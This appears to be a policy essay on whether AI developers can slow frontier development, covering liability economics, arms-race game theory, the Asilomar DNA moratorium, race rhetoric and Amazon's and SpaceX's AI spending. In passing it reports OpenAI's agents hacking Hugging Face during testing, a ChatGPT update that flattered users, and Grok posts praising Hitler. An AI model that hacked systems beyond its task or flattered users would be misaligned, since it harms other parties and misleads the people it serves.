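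Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the leaders' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, though they also propose a way to structure safety talks between companies. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, thinks technology executives are too competitive to form a cartel. That may reassure Gomez, but it should worry Amodei, because executives who can't keep an agreement to raise prices may also be unable to keep one to slow down.

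### How far liability goes

Zuckerberg's liability argument is easier to test with numbers than the others. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to train a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm to other people. A delay would cost the company $20 billion and remove the risk.

Without the delay, the expected harm to society is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, so society would be better off accepting the delay's $20 billion cost. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth. If a court ordered it to pay $5 trillion, it would go bankrupt after paying the first trillion, and its shareholders wouldn't owe the rest. Its own expected loss is therefore 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. That is less than the cost of the delay, so the company trains the model straight away.

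Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay in full what it legally owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) used a mathematical model of accidents to show that people or companies take too little care if they can cause more harm than they have assets to pay for, even under a rule that makes them liable for all of it. This can happen even to a large, well-run company if the potential harm exceeds its assets.

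In general, a company weighs the chance of the accident multiplied by the harm or its own value, whichever is smaller. With the same $20 billion delay, its decision changes with the chance of disaster:

| Chance of disaster | Company's expected loss | Society's expected loss | Does the company delay? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $5 billion | No | No |
| 1% | $10 billion | $50 billion | No | Yes |
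| 3% | $30 billion | $150 billion | Yes | Yes |

Liability leads a company to the wrong decision when the risk is between 0.4% and 2%. Below that range, delay isn't worth its cost to anyone, and above it, the company delays out of self-interest. A company worth $5 trillion would make the right choice at any level of risk, so the argument for relying on liability is stronger for a large company like Alphabet or Meta than for a young developer.

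The company also has little reason to limit the size of a disaster. Suppose better containment would cut the harm from $5 trillion to $2 trillion without making the accident less likely. Society's expected loss would fall by $30 billion, but the company would go bankrupt either way and save nothing.

Real courts would probably weaken the incentive further. If victims had a 50% chance of proving which model caused the damage, the company's expected loss would halve to $5 billion. And nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. But liability should work reasonably well for ordinary harms, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. A trillion-dollar company could even pay for the damage from the botnet that Amodei fears, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

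### Can anything fill the gap?

Damage to its reputation adds less than one might expect to a company's losses from a disaster. The $1 trillion in the example is what investors would pay for the company, including all its future business, so a loss of the full amount already includes the value of its reputation. Reputation matters more after small accidents. An incident that does $100 million of damage might cost a developer billions in lost customers, and the precautions that prevent small accidents may prevent some large ones too.

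Insurance could help more. If a law required the company to insure itself against the full $5 trillion, a fair premium would be $50 billion for training immediately and nothing for waiting, so the company would choose the $20 billion delay. This works only if the insurer can see whether the company waited. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the insured company has no reason to take care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, likewise concluded that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe care and to weaken them when they can't. Embedded evaluators might give insurers the information they need.

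But an insurer that promised to pay $5 trillion might itself be unable to pay. Shavell also found that such requirements can keep companies with few assets out of an activity even when their participation would benefit society. Gomez would presumably object to that too.

Zuckerberg's point about customers is partly right, because an agent that ignores instructions is a bad product. But customers mostly look after their own interests. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the victim was another company, and the agents were being tested, not working for a customer. Some customers may also want help with something harmful, and an agent that obeys them is aligned with its user but still dangerous to everyone else.

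Defenders of the market can fairly answer that governments make mistakes too. If a regulator believed the chance of disaster was 1% when it was really 0.1%, it would impose a delay costing $20 billion to prevent $5 billion of expected harm. Nobody can measure these chances well, and a regulator that gets blamed for accidents but not for the medicines a delay holds back will tend to be too cautious. This is a good reason to choose rules officials can revise as evidence comes in, but it doesn't show that companies would do better, since they have to guess at the same chances and bear less of the harm when they guess too low.

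### What customers and investors have done

If Zuckerberg and Huang are right, evidence from 2025 and 2026 should show customers and investors punishing developers for safety failures. That evidence is mixed, and most of it can be read in more than one way.

Customers react to faults they can see. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with almost anything they wrote. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But in July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Officials had probably negotiated most of that contract before the posts appeared, so the announcement shows only that the posts didn't stop them from going ahead.

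Customers can also switch suppliers quickly. When the US government blocked Anthropic's latest models in June 2026, Cohere reported "huge" interest from new customers (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). But these customers were worried about losing access, not about whether Anthropic's models were safe.

Caution doesn't seem to have ruined any AI developer. Muse became popular despite its delay, and Anthropic's record share listing came after Amodei spent two months warning about the dangers of AI. But nobody knows how many users Muse would have had if Meta had launched it earlier, and Anthropic's investors may simply have liked its growth. Yank-Jacobs expects the pressure on careful developers to increase now that Meta's newest model, Muse Wonder, ranks among the most capable.

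At least a few customers want developers to go faster, judging by the consumers' lawsuit that Stan described.

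## The view that developers can slow down on their own

Some critics think developers have more choice about racing than they admit, and that "we would slow down if others did" is partly an excuse. These critics have little else in common. Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, thinks advanced AI could kill everyone. Sacks, who in September dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves, thinks such fears are overblown.

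### Why AI may not be an arms race

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, begins with an ordinary arms race between two players. Building weapons costs a player 1 unit, and a player with more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns, which is worth 10. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does. She then supposes that building might destroy everything instead. Her rules give one player these payoffs:

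| Chance that building destroys everything | Neither builds | Build alone | Hold back alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

If building AI is certain to destroy everything, a player has no reason to build just because a rival does. The player loses everything either way, and building wastes another unit. If the chance of destruction is 50%, each player does best by copying the other. Grace wrote in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023) that one side can win a normal arms race, but the AI itself may win this one.

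If p is the chance of destruction, a player who builds alone has an expected payoff of 9 − 20p, which falls below zero once p passes 45%. But if the rival will build anyway, holding back is better only when p is above 90%. Grace made these numbers up, and she notes that extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times the price of the research. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 10, the first threshold drops from 45% to about 1%. The second stays at 90%, because the rival's project brings the danger whether or not the player joins in. In this model, two frightened developers have a good reason to stop together but much less reason to stop alone.

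Grace has another model that does support this view. Each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and some of its safety work also makes the other player's AI safer. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival does no safety work. A player that works only on safety cannot finish first, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival. Grace finds that this is still the better choice, because the player values a safer winner more than a 50% chance of winning unsafely. The result depends on the rival using the research, which a company in a hurry might not do. She claims only that it is far from obvious whether a worried developer should speed up.

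### Technologies that people held back

Grace also argues that restraint is common. She lists valuable technologies that people slowed out of caution or ethical concern, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. Countries barely pursue human cloning, though they never explicitly agreed not to.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The value at stake was hundreds of billions of dollars or more, but AI Impacts couldn't tell who would have captured it, so the incentive for those involved may have been closer to $10 billion. AI developers expect to keep a good share of the earnings from their models, which makes restraint harder for them.

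One of Grace's examples is the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, which join DNA from different organisms. It shows how restraint can start and how it can fail. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could spread cancer and urged Berg to stop the work. Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg saw no real danger at first. But Mertz gave up the project, and after talking to colleagues, Berg decided not to go ahead.

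One laboratory's restraint delayed the field only briefly. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone animal DNA in bacteria. Cohen and Boyer later patented the basic method, and Mertz got little credit.

The joint pause came afterwards, in July 1974, when a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Berg, asked scientists to put off certain experiments voluntarily. Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone complied, including scientists who disagreed, although nobody enforced the request. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California recommended safety guidelines. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, then made the guidelines a condition of its funding.

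The committee's request covered only three types of experiment, partly to make agreement more likely, and the scientists knew that a conference would soon review the question. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that the field's small size helped, and that commercial pressure would make a similar consensus harder today.

The scientists also had self-interested reasons for caution. On the last night at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin described what they might owe if their research hurt someone, and his talk frightened many of them into producing recommendations the next day. They also wanted to avoid outside regulation. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later explanation that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

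Commercial interests soon tested these arrangements. Stanford filed for a patent in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi recounts that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene. But Grace found that companies followed the guidelines more strictly than most universities did, though they didn't have to. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation around Boston enabled commercial biotechnology to operate there.

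The moratorium is good evidence that competitors can pause together without a law, but weaker evidence that one developer can slow the field alone. Still, the joint pause might never have happened if Pollack hadn't complained and Berg hadn't listened. The feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so nobody knows whether the scientists would have accepted a pause of several years. Pollack thought he would probably have explained the risk away if the experiment had been his own. The head of an AI company has the same problem when judging the safety of its next model, with far more money at stake.

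### How talk of a race helps to create one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race carries risks apart from those of an actual race. The risks they considered include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict.

In an assurance game, such as the one in the 50% row of Grace's table, a company races only if it expects its rival to race. A politician or chief executive can therefore start a race that neither company wanted by persuading each that the other will never stop.

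Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how American companies have used the idea of a race with China. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One official later concluded that the claim about China was a sales pitch. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including in arguments for building data centres faster and loosening copyright rules.

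Amodei also helped spread the idea. In 2024 he proposed that a group of allied countries develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips, and he still supports export controls.

Such talk can also weaken the people abroad who favour restraint. The published Action Plan opened by declaring that the United States was racing for global dominance in AI. At a meeting in Shanghai around that time, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If American officials then cite the lack of Chinese guardrails as a reason to hurry, they are citing a problem that American talk of a race helped to cause.

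But rhetoric can't explain all of the competition. OpenAI and Anthropic want the same customers and engineers, and they would compete for them even if nobody had ever called AI development a race. The argument is strongest for rivalry between governments, which know less about each other's plans and can more easily assume the worst about them.

### Sacks's dare

Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and still chairs the President's council of science advisers. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a September post in which he told the two companies that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could "agree not to build it". He refused to support an antitrust waiver, which he thought would let them form a cartel, or an approval process that replaced product liability. Berkowitz quotes him as writing that if they didn't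 slow down, people would know the appeal for restraint was "another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means a company gets the rules written to suit itself.

Sacks's test can't distinguish an insincere developer from a sincere one that is afraid to go first, though it is fair to ask a company that warns of catastrophe what it will do by itself. At L = 300 in the earlier worked example, a company prefers a joint slowdown but still races if it expects its rival to. Sacks also played down the legal problem. If two leading companies agree not to build a product, they are doing roughly what the consumers who sued on September 18 allege. A company that slows down without consulting anyone runs much less risk of such a lawsuit, so his dare makes more sense when addressed to each company separately.

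Sacks doesn't want a slowdown for its own sake. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure set off new calls for regulation. If OpenAI and Anthropic don't slow down, Sacks gets the outcome he prefers and can also call them hypocrites.

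OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed plans without waiting for the government to act, though neither delay comes close to agreeing not to build superintelligence. OpenAI had already put off its share listing before Sacks posted his dare, which Altman explained by the amount of safety work the company had to do. In November, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed its next training run.

### Whether the leader should set the pace

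Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, had just reported two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make other companies adopt tests and audits it already carries out.

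Karpf's most detailed criticism is of embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits beside its staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will sooner or later apply to join them. If evaluators earn comparable salaries, the money will probably come from people who are heavily invested in Anthropic. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. Without that requirement, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

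This is a strong case against letting the industry supervise itself, and it resembles Gomez's warning about credit rating firms. Karpf goes too far in saying that every proposal favours Anthropic, since a limit on the speed of the most capable models would bind the leader first. His objection is also weaker against a slowdown by Anthropic alone, because nobody would have to trust Amodei to set the pace for other companies, and a company in the lead can give up some time without falling behind.

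### The race to the top

When people ask why a company worried about AI builds it at all, Amodei has long answered with what he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes the safety methods it develops so that rivals can use them, and detailed analyses of the risks so that the public can judge developers better. Its reputation for responsible practices attracts recruits, and rivals adopt the practices to compete for the same people. Amodei reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but thinks people underestimate how strongly these forces work against it.

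If he is right, a developer that acts alone can change the whole industry. But he admits that the strategy has a tension, because Anthropic has more influence when it leads, yet "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Mowshowitz sees that admission as the main problem, because Anthropic's lead gives its rivals a reason to race too. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, the method still works from second place, though less powerfully. So Anthropic might keep much of its influence even if it gave up its lead. How much is the crucial question, and nobody has measured it. Amodei says Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does, but not always.

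OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control advanced AI, and some of its employees later left to found Anthropic because they wanted to take more care. The two companies may have improved safety practices, but both also added to the competition.

Mowshowitz also doubts the evidence from recruits. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much those practices matter to engineers. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

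Rivals have copied some practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, when 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write similar policies. Anthropic's example probably helped, but outside evaluators and governments were also pressing for such policies. Embedded evaluators may be spreading in the same way. Anthropic committed to them 17 days before its main rivals signed the White House accord, which also provides for outside evaluators.

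Developers can be slow to copy their rivals' safety practices, and may copy them only in part. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that its main rivals normally publish with a new model. Researchers at other companies criticised the omission, and xAI published a short report in August.

The most demanding promise, to pause even if rivals didn't, was weakened the most. Anthropic's original policy implied that it would pause, alone if necessary, when its safeguards weren't ready. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. In February 2026 Anthropic also moved away from hard commitments. The employee who led the rewrite didn't think it was good for careful developers to slow down by themselves when others wouldn't.

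Companies seem willing to copy a published framework or an outside review, both of which take little time. The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November will be a harder test of that willingness, because a rival that adopts it can't use its best model to help with capability research for two weeks each time it advances the frontier.

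## Amazon: building more while others call for restraint

A developer that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals. Amazon is less exposed to that risk because it makes money from several competing developers. It rents computing power to them, sells access to their models and owns part of Anthropic. It also plans to spend more on building in 2026 than in any previous year.

### Amazon's roles

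AWS, the cloud business, earns most of Amazon's operating income (profit before interest, tax and investment gains). Based on figures from Amazon (2026), AWS accounted for 23% of the company's sales between July and September 2026 ($46.0 billion of $201.9 billion) but 63% of its operating income ($17.8 billion of $28.1 billion).

Amazon also designs chips. Trainium is a processor for training and running AI models, and competes with Nvidia's processors. Graviton is a general-purpose processor, which agents need whenever they use ordinary software. Customers' spending commitments for each chip grew more than twentyfold in a year, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's October call with investors. Amazon plans to start selling Trainium for use outside AWS at the end of 2027.

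AWS customers can run models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. In the third quarter Amazon added new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, and from the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects six to eight models to each be able to handle at least 95% of customers' work within two or three years. He thinks most customers will use several because "there is not one tool to rule the world" (quoted in Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). If he's right, Amazon doesn't depend on any particular developer winning.

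Amazon also develops its own models, which it sells under the name Nova. WIRED's *AWS CEO Matt Garman Wants to Reassert Amazon’s Cloud Dominance* mentions them alongside the company's chips and data centres. But none of the models Amazon listed among the quarter's additions to Bedrock was its own.

Amazon's online shop gives it another reason to care who builds the best agents. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from the shop. An agent that shops for someone bypasses the adverts that bring Amazon much of its profit (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*).

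### What Amazon stands to gain from Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed its ties to Amazon in the prospectus for its share listing. According to Herrera, Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, even if it doesn't use the capacity. It has committed to spend at least $389.9 billion on computing from all its suppliers, more than a quarter of it on AWS.

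Spread evenly, the $110 billion comes to $11 billion a year, or about 6% of what AWS now earns annually. Anthropic would owe this money even if it trained models more slowly. Amazon could still lose any Anthropic spending above that minimum, and its shares in Anthropic might be worth less. But if some of Anthropic's customers switched to OpenAI's models, Amazon could sell them those models through Bedrock. So a slowdown by Anthropic alone would probably hurt Amazon much less than it would hurt Anthropic.

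If every developer slowed down, AWS would have more to lose, because developers would need less computing for training. But according to 鲍, running models for customers already brings in more than half of AWS's AI revenue, and the share is rising. Developers who slowed work on new capabilities could keep selling their existing models.

Amazon's profits already move with Anthropic's value. Its third-quarter net income fell from $21.2 billion a year earlier to $20.7 billion, although its operating income rose by 61%. Net income fell mainly because the year-earlier figure included a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on Amazon's investment in Anthropic.

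### What Amazon is spending

Amazon's capital expenditure was $128 billion in 2025. In February 2026 it planned to spend $200 billion that year, and in July it raised the plan to about $220 billion, 72% more than in 2025. Most of this is for AI data centres, but the total also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). In October Jassy kept the plan at $220 billion and told investors to expect significantly more in 2027.

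Amazon's finance chief put the company's third-quarter capital spending at $75.9 billion, up from $53.1 billion in the second quarter (陆, 2026, *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街*). This is cash capital expenditure (金融界, 2026, *AWS连续六季加速，亚马逊却遭抛售*), meaning money that Amazon paid out during the quarter. Published figures for the quarter differ because some analysts subtract what a company gets back from equipment sales and incentives, and some add equipment that it leases.

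Amazon's spending rose 43% in three months, but its plan for the year didn't change. If it keeps to $220 billion, spending in the first and fourth quarters will total only $91 billion, an average of about $45 billion each. Third-quarter spending was unusually high, probably because of when suppliers delivered equipment and Amazon paid for it.

The effect on Amazon's cash is easier to see over a full year:

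| Twelve months to the end of September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $130.7 billion | $168.3 billion |
| Property and equipment, after sales and incentives | $115.9 billion | $210.7 billion |
| Free cash flow | $14.8 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Amazon's operations brought in 29% more cash than the year before, but its spending on property and equipment rose 82%, an increase it attributes mainly to AI. It now spends about $1.25 on these assets for every dollar its operations bring in. Jassy says the company can afford it. A business whose operations bring in $168 billion a year can borrow a lot, but it can't keep widening the gap at this rate for many years.

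### Jassy's reasons

Jassy's main reason for building is that customers want more computing than Amazon can supply. In October he told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, a rate of more than 2 million a year, and that "customers are gobbling it up". He had already said that customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*).

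Jassy had already described the shortage in a letter to shareholders, quoted by longform.social. He wrote that AWS had added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 and expected to double its total by the end of 2027, yet still had "unserved demand". Two large customers had asked to buy all the Graviton capacity available in 2026, but Amazon turned them down because other customers needed it too.

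Some of the best evidence for his claim is the order backlog, the value of services that customers have contracted for but Amazon hasn't yet delivered. It stood at $578 billion in October, at least double the figure a year earlier and about three years of AWS's revenue at the current rate. But if the backlog includes all of Anthropic's minimum commitment, that one customer accounts for nearly a fifth of it, and Anthropic is a young company that must keep growing to pay.

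Jassy also argues that AI helps to sell everything else AWS offers. Companies that keep their data with AWS want to run AI models near it, and those models use more of AWS's ordinary storage and processing. The extra revenue pays for better services, which attract more companies. He calls this a flywheel. He estimates that about 85% of the world's spending on information technology still goes on systems that organisations run on their own premises, so he sees plenty of room to grow. He contrasts AWS's approach with renting out chips for short periods, a business that he thinks depends on computing staying scarce.

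Above all, he thinks the opportunity won't come again. On the October call he described AI as the biggest technological change of our lifetimes and argued that Amazon must invest to keep its lead. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue within five to ten years. To get there from today's $184 billion, it would have to grow by about 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten. Its growth rate has risen for six quarters in a row, reaching 39.3% in the third quarter, up from 37% in the second. That makes the forecast for 2027 believable, but few businesses this size have kept growing so fast for long.

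Jassy's reasons would apply even if all the frontier developers agreed to pace themselves, provided that customers kept buying, because they don't depend on a fear that someone else will build a more capable model first. The lead he wants to keep is over other cloud providers. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had just reported growth of 48%. Herrera notes that AWS, which started earlier and is larger, grows more slowly than its rivals, and that this has increased the pressure on Amazon to show that demand for its services is just as strong.

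After the October report, Amazon's shares fell by 5% at first in after-hours trading, and later by more than 7%. 陆 blames the capital expenditure, but Amazon also earned only $1.89 a share, when analysts had expected $1.97, and its forecast of operating profit for the last quarter of the year was low. Advertising had slowed too. Some of the weakness came from moving Prime Day, its big annual sale, into the second quarter, which took about four percentage points off sales growth in the third. The fall in the shares is therefore a poor measure of what investors think of AI spending alone.

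### Garman's case against moratoriums

Amazon needs sites for its chips, but many towns and cities no longer want data centres. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, responded to them on October 2 in *The race our nation can't afford to lose* (Garman, 2026). He compares data centres to the interstate highways the US government began building in 1956, except that private companies are paying this time. He believes the countries that lead in AI will shape it and benefit most from it, and that a lapse could leave the United States permanently behind.

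He mainly criticised moratoriums, or temporary bans, on building data centres. He counted more than 100 such proposals across the country and warned that by adopting them the United States "could be writing its own losing ticket to this race".

This argument works better against a national ban than against a local one. If a single city refuses a data centre, the company can usually build it somewhere else, and the country loses little capacity. But if a hundred places refuse at once, including those with the most spare electricity, the delay could be serious. Garman doesn't distinguish between these cases, and a city council only has to decide whether to allow a data centre in its own city.

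Much of the essay disputes what Garman calls myths. He writes that Amazon's average data centre uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day, about as much as 42 American households, compared with about 170,000 gallons for a typical data centre. He adds that golf courses in the United States use around 200 times as much water as all of Amazon's data centres. These figures usefully correct the claim that a typical data centre uses five million gallons a day, but they seem to count only the water that the buildings use directly, and power stations need water too. A large data centre could also strain a dry town's water supply even if the national average is low.

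Garman blames an old grid for rising electricity prices, and points out that prices have fallen in some states with many data centres, such as Indiana and Mississippi, though they have risen in Illinois and New York. These comparisons are weak evidence of how data centres affect prices, because fuel costs, weather and local regulation also affect them. A fairer test would estimate what households on the same grid would have paid without the data centres.

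He also mentions reports that other countries spread false information about data centres to trick Americans into slowing down. Even if those reports are true, residents can have good reasons to object to a particular building.

Amazon's other argument is that people already depend on data centres. In July Shannon Kellogg, an AWS policy executive, called them part of the fabric of the economy and said that new factories and electric transport were also raising demand for power. "AI is part of the story, but not the whole story," he said (Kellogg, 2026, *Shannon Kellogg Full Transcript 7.31.26*). Garman made a similar point on a podcast in October, when he argued that communities wouldn't agree to go without Netflix.

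But a moratorium on new data centres wouldn't shut down the existing ones that Netflix uses. In the Fox News survey that prompted the discussion, cited in The News International's *Amazon CEO points to Netflix as data centre backlash grows* (2026), 71% of registered voters opposed a local data centre built to support AI. Someone could oppose such a data centre and still watch Netflix without contradiction.

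### What Amazon offered

Garman's essay came with concessions. Amazon promised to stop asking local governments to sign non-disclosure agreements, which have kept residents from learning who wanted to build near them (Gil, 2026, *Amazon Is Making Concessions to Data Center Critics*). It also promised that its data centres wouldn't push up local electricity bills and that it would publish yearly figures on its energy and water use (AFP, 2026, *Amazon vows $1 bn for data center towns, decries 'myths'*). The promise on bills builds on a White House pledge Amazon had already signed to protect households from higher costs caused by data centres.

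Amazon will put more than $1 billion over five years into schools, job training, water and energy conservation, and other local projects in communities where it has data centres. But it had already spent more than $1 billion in such communities over the previous three years, according to AP's *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities amid backlash against rollouts* (2026). Unless the new money adds to its existing spending, Amazon may be promising less each year than it spent before. The programme would also cost about $200 million a year, less than a thousandth of Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026.

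The end of secrecy may matter more. Residents who hear about a project early have more time to oppose it, so Amazon could lose some sites through this concession. Outsiders will also be able to check Garman's claims about water against the yearly figures.

### Opposition from residents and employees

*A city paused AI data centres. Amazon probed its engineers* (Stan, 2026) reports that local groups blocked or delayed 75 data-centre projects, worth $130 billion together, in the first three months of 2026. The number of active groups more than doubled, to 833 in 49 states. These figures cover the whole industry. The project total overstates how much construction the country has lost, because it includes projects that were only delayed.

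According to The Executive Brief's *Amazon engineers blast $200 billion AI buildout after 30,000 layoffs*, legislators in 14 states were considering outright bans, and a dozen states were weighing moratoriums. In Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near Los Angeles, 86% of voters supported a permanent ban.

Amazon has sometimes given way. In July 2025 it withdrew plans for a data-centre campus in Louisa County, Virginia, after residents objected. But it kept two other campuses in the county, where it had earlier announced $11 billion of investment. Elsewhere, local governments have been eager to have it. In *Amazon Investing $10 Billion in Montgomery County*, the Missouri Department of Economic Development celebrates a new campus. Amazon's contributions to the community there include $3 million for emergency dispatch services.

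The opposition has had no visible effect on Amazon's total spending so far. Amazon raised its spending plan for 2026 in July and kept it at that level in October. This is weak evidence about later years, because Amazon must have secured many of its current construction sites before most of these groups existed, and losing a site in 2026 might not reduce its spending until 2027 or 2028.

Some of the critics work for Amazon. In November 2025 more than 1,000 employees signed an open letter organised by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. They objected to how fast the company was developing AI and warned of damage to democracy, jobs and the climate. They asked Amazon to power its data centres with clean energy and to give ordinary staff a say in how it uses AI. Amazon laid off about 30,000 people between late 2025 and early 2026. Engineers who later criticised the building programme contrasted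 these cuts with the $200 billion the company then planned to spend.

On June 9, 2026, the city council in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters, passed a moratorium on new data centres. Three Amazon engineers, Patrick Schloesser, Darius Irani and Liesl Wigand, had testified in favour of regulating them. They say Amazon placed them under investigation the next day. They filed a civil-rights complaint accusing the company of retaliating against them for political speech, which a Seattle ordinance protects.

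The timing fits their account but doesn't prove it, since a company can have other reasons to open an investigation. Even so, an investigation like this could discourage other employees from speaking publicly.

### Data centres and the pace of AI

Garman's essay is about buildings, so a person could accept all of it and still want developers to pace the growth of capabilities. Amazon's opposition to moratoriums therefore doesn't show that it opposes pacing. Its absence from the September accord doesn't establish its policy either, since most signatories were frontier developers.

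In October, Jassy presented AI security to investors as something Amazon supplies. He described how Bedrock keeps customers' data private and promoted AWS Continuum, a service that finds and repairs software flaws. He said that Continuum had attracted more interest than any previous AWS security product, and that frontier models were now finding flaws at an unprecedented rate. More capable models therefore create some of the demand for Amazon's security services. Amazon has also previewed Strands Box, free software that limits what an agent can do and which systems it can reach. Developers could use both products whether or not they agreed to slow down.

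Amazon has made a more formal commitment about its own models. In 2024 it joined the Seoul promise to write a safety policy, and in February 2025 it published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. The framework covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and automating AI research. If a model reaches a critical level in any of them, Amazon promises not to deploy it without adequate safeguards.

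But this promise covers only the deployment of a finished model. The framework doesn't commit Amazon to supporting or opposing limits on how quickly it or anyone else develops more capable models.

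## SpaceX: endorsing a slowdown while building

Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for pacing on September 12, but on October 20 SpaceX told investors that it would roughly double its capital spending in the next quarter. This puts him in a more awkward position than Amazon's leaders, who could keep building through the autumn without contradicting anything they had said.

### How a rocket company became an AI company

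SpaceX announced on February 2, 2026 that it was buying xAI, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026). The purchase included X, the social network once called Twitter, which xAI already owned.

xAI was expensive to run. Tunguz, in *SpaceX S1 analysis*, gives figures for 2025 from the documents SpaceX filed for its share listing. The AI business, including X, had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of about twice that, and capital expenditure of $12.7 billion. Starlink's operating profit of about $4.4 billion wouldn't have covered even the loss. The June listing and a $25 billion bond sale changed this, leaving SpaceX with $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of that month, as SpaceX (2026) told investors in August. In the listing documents SpaceX had said that most of its value would come from AI, not rockets (The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit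 $1trn in revenue by 2030*).

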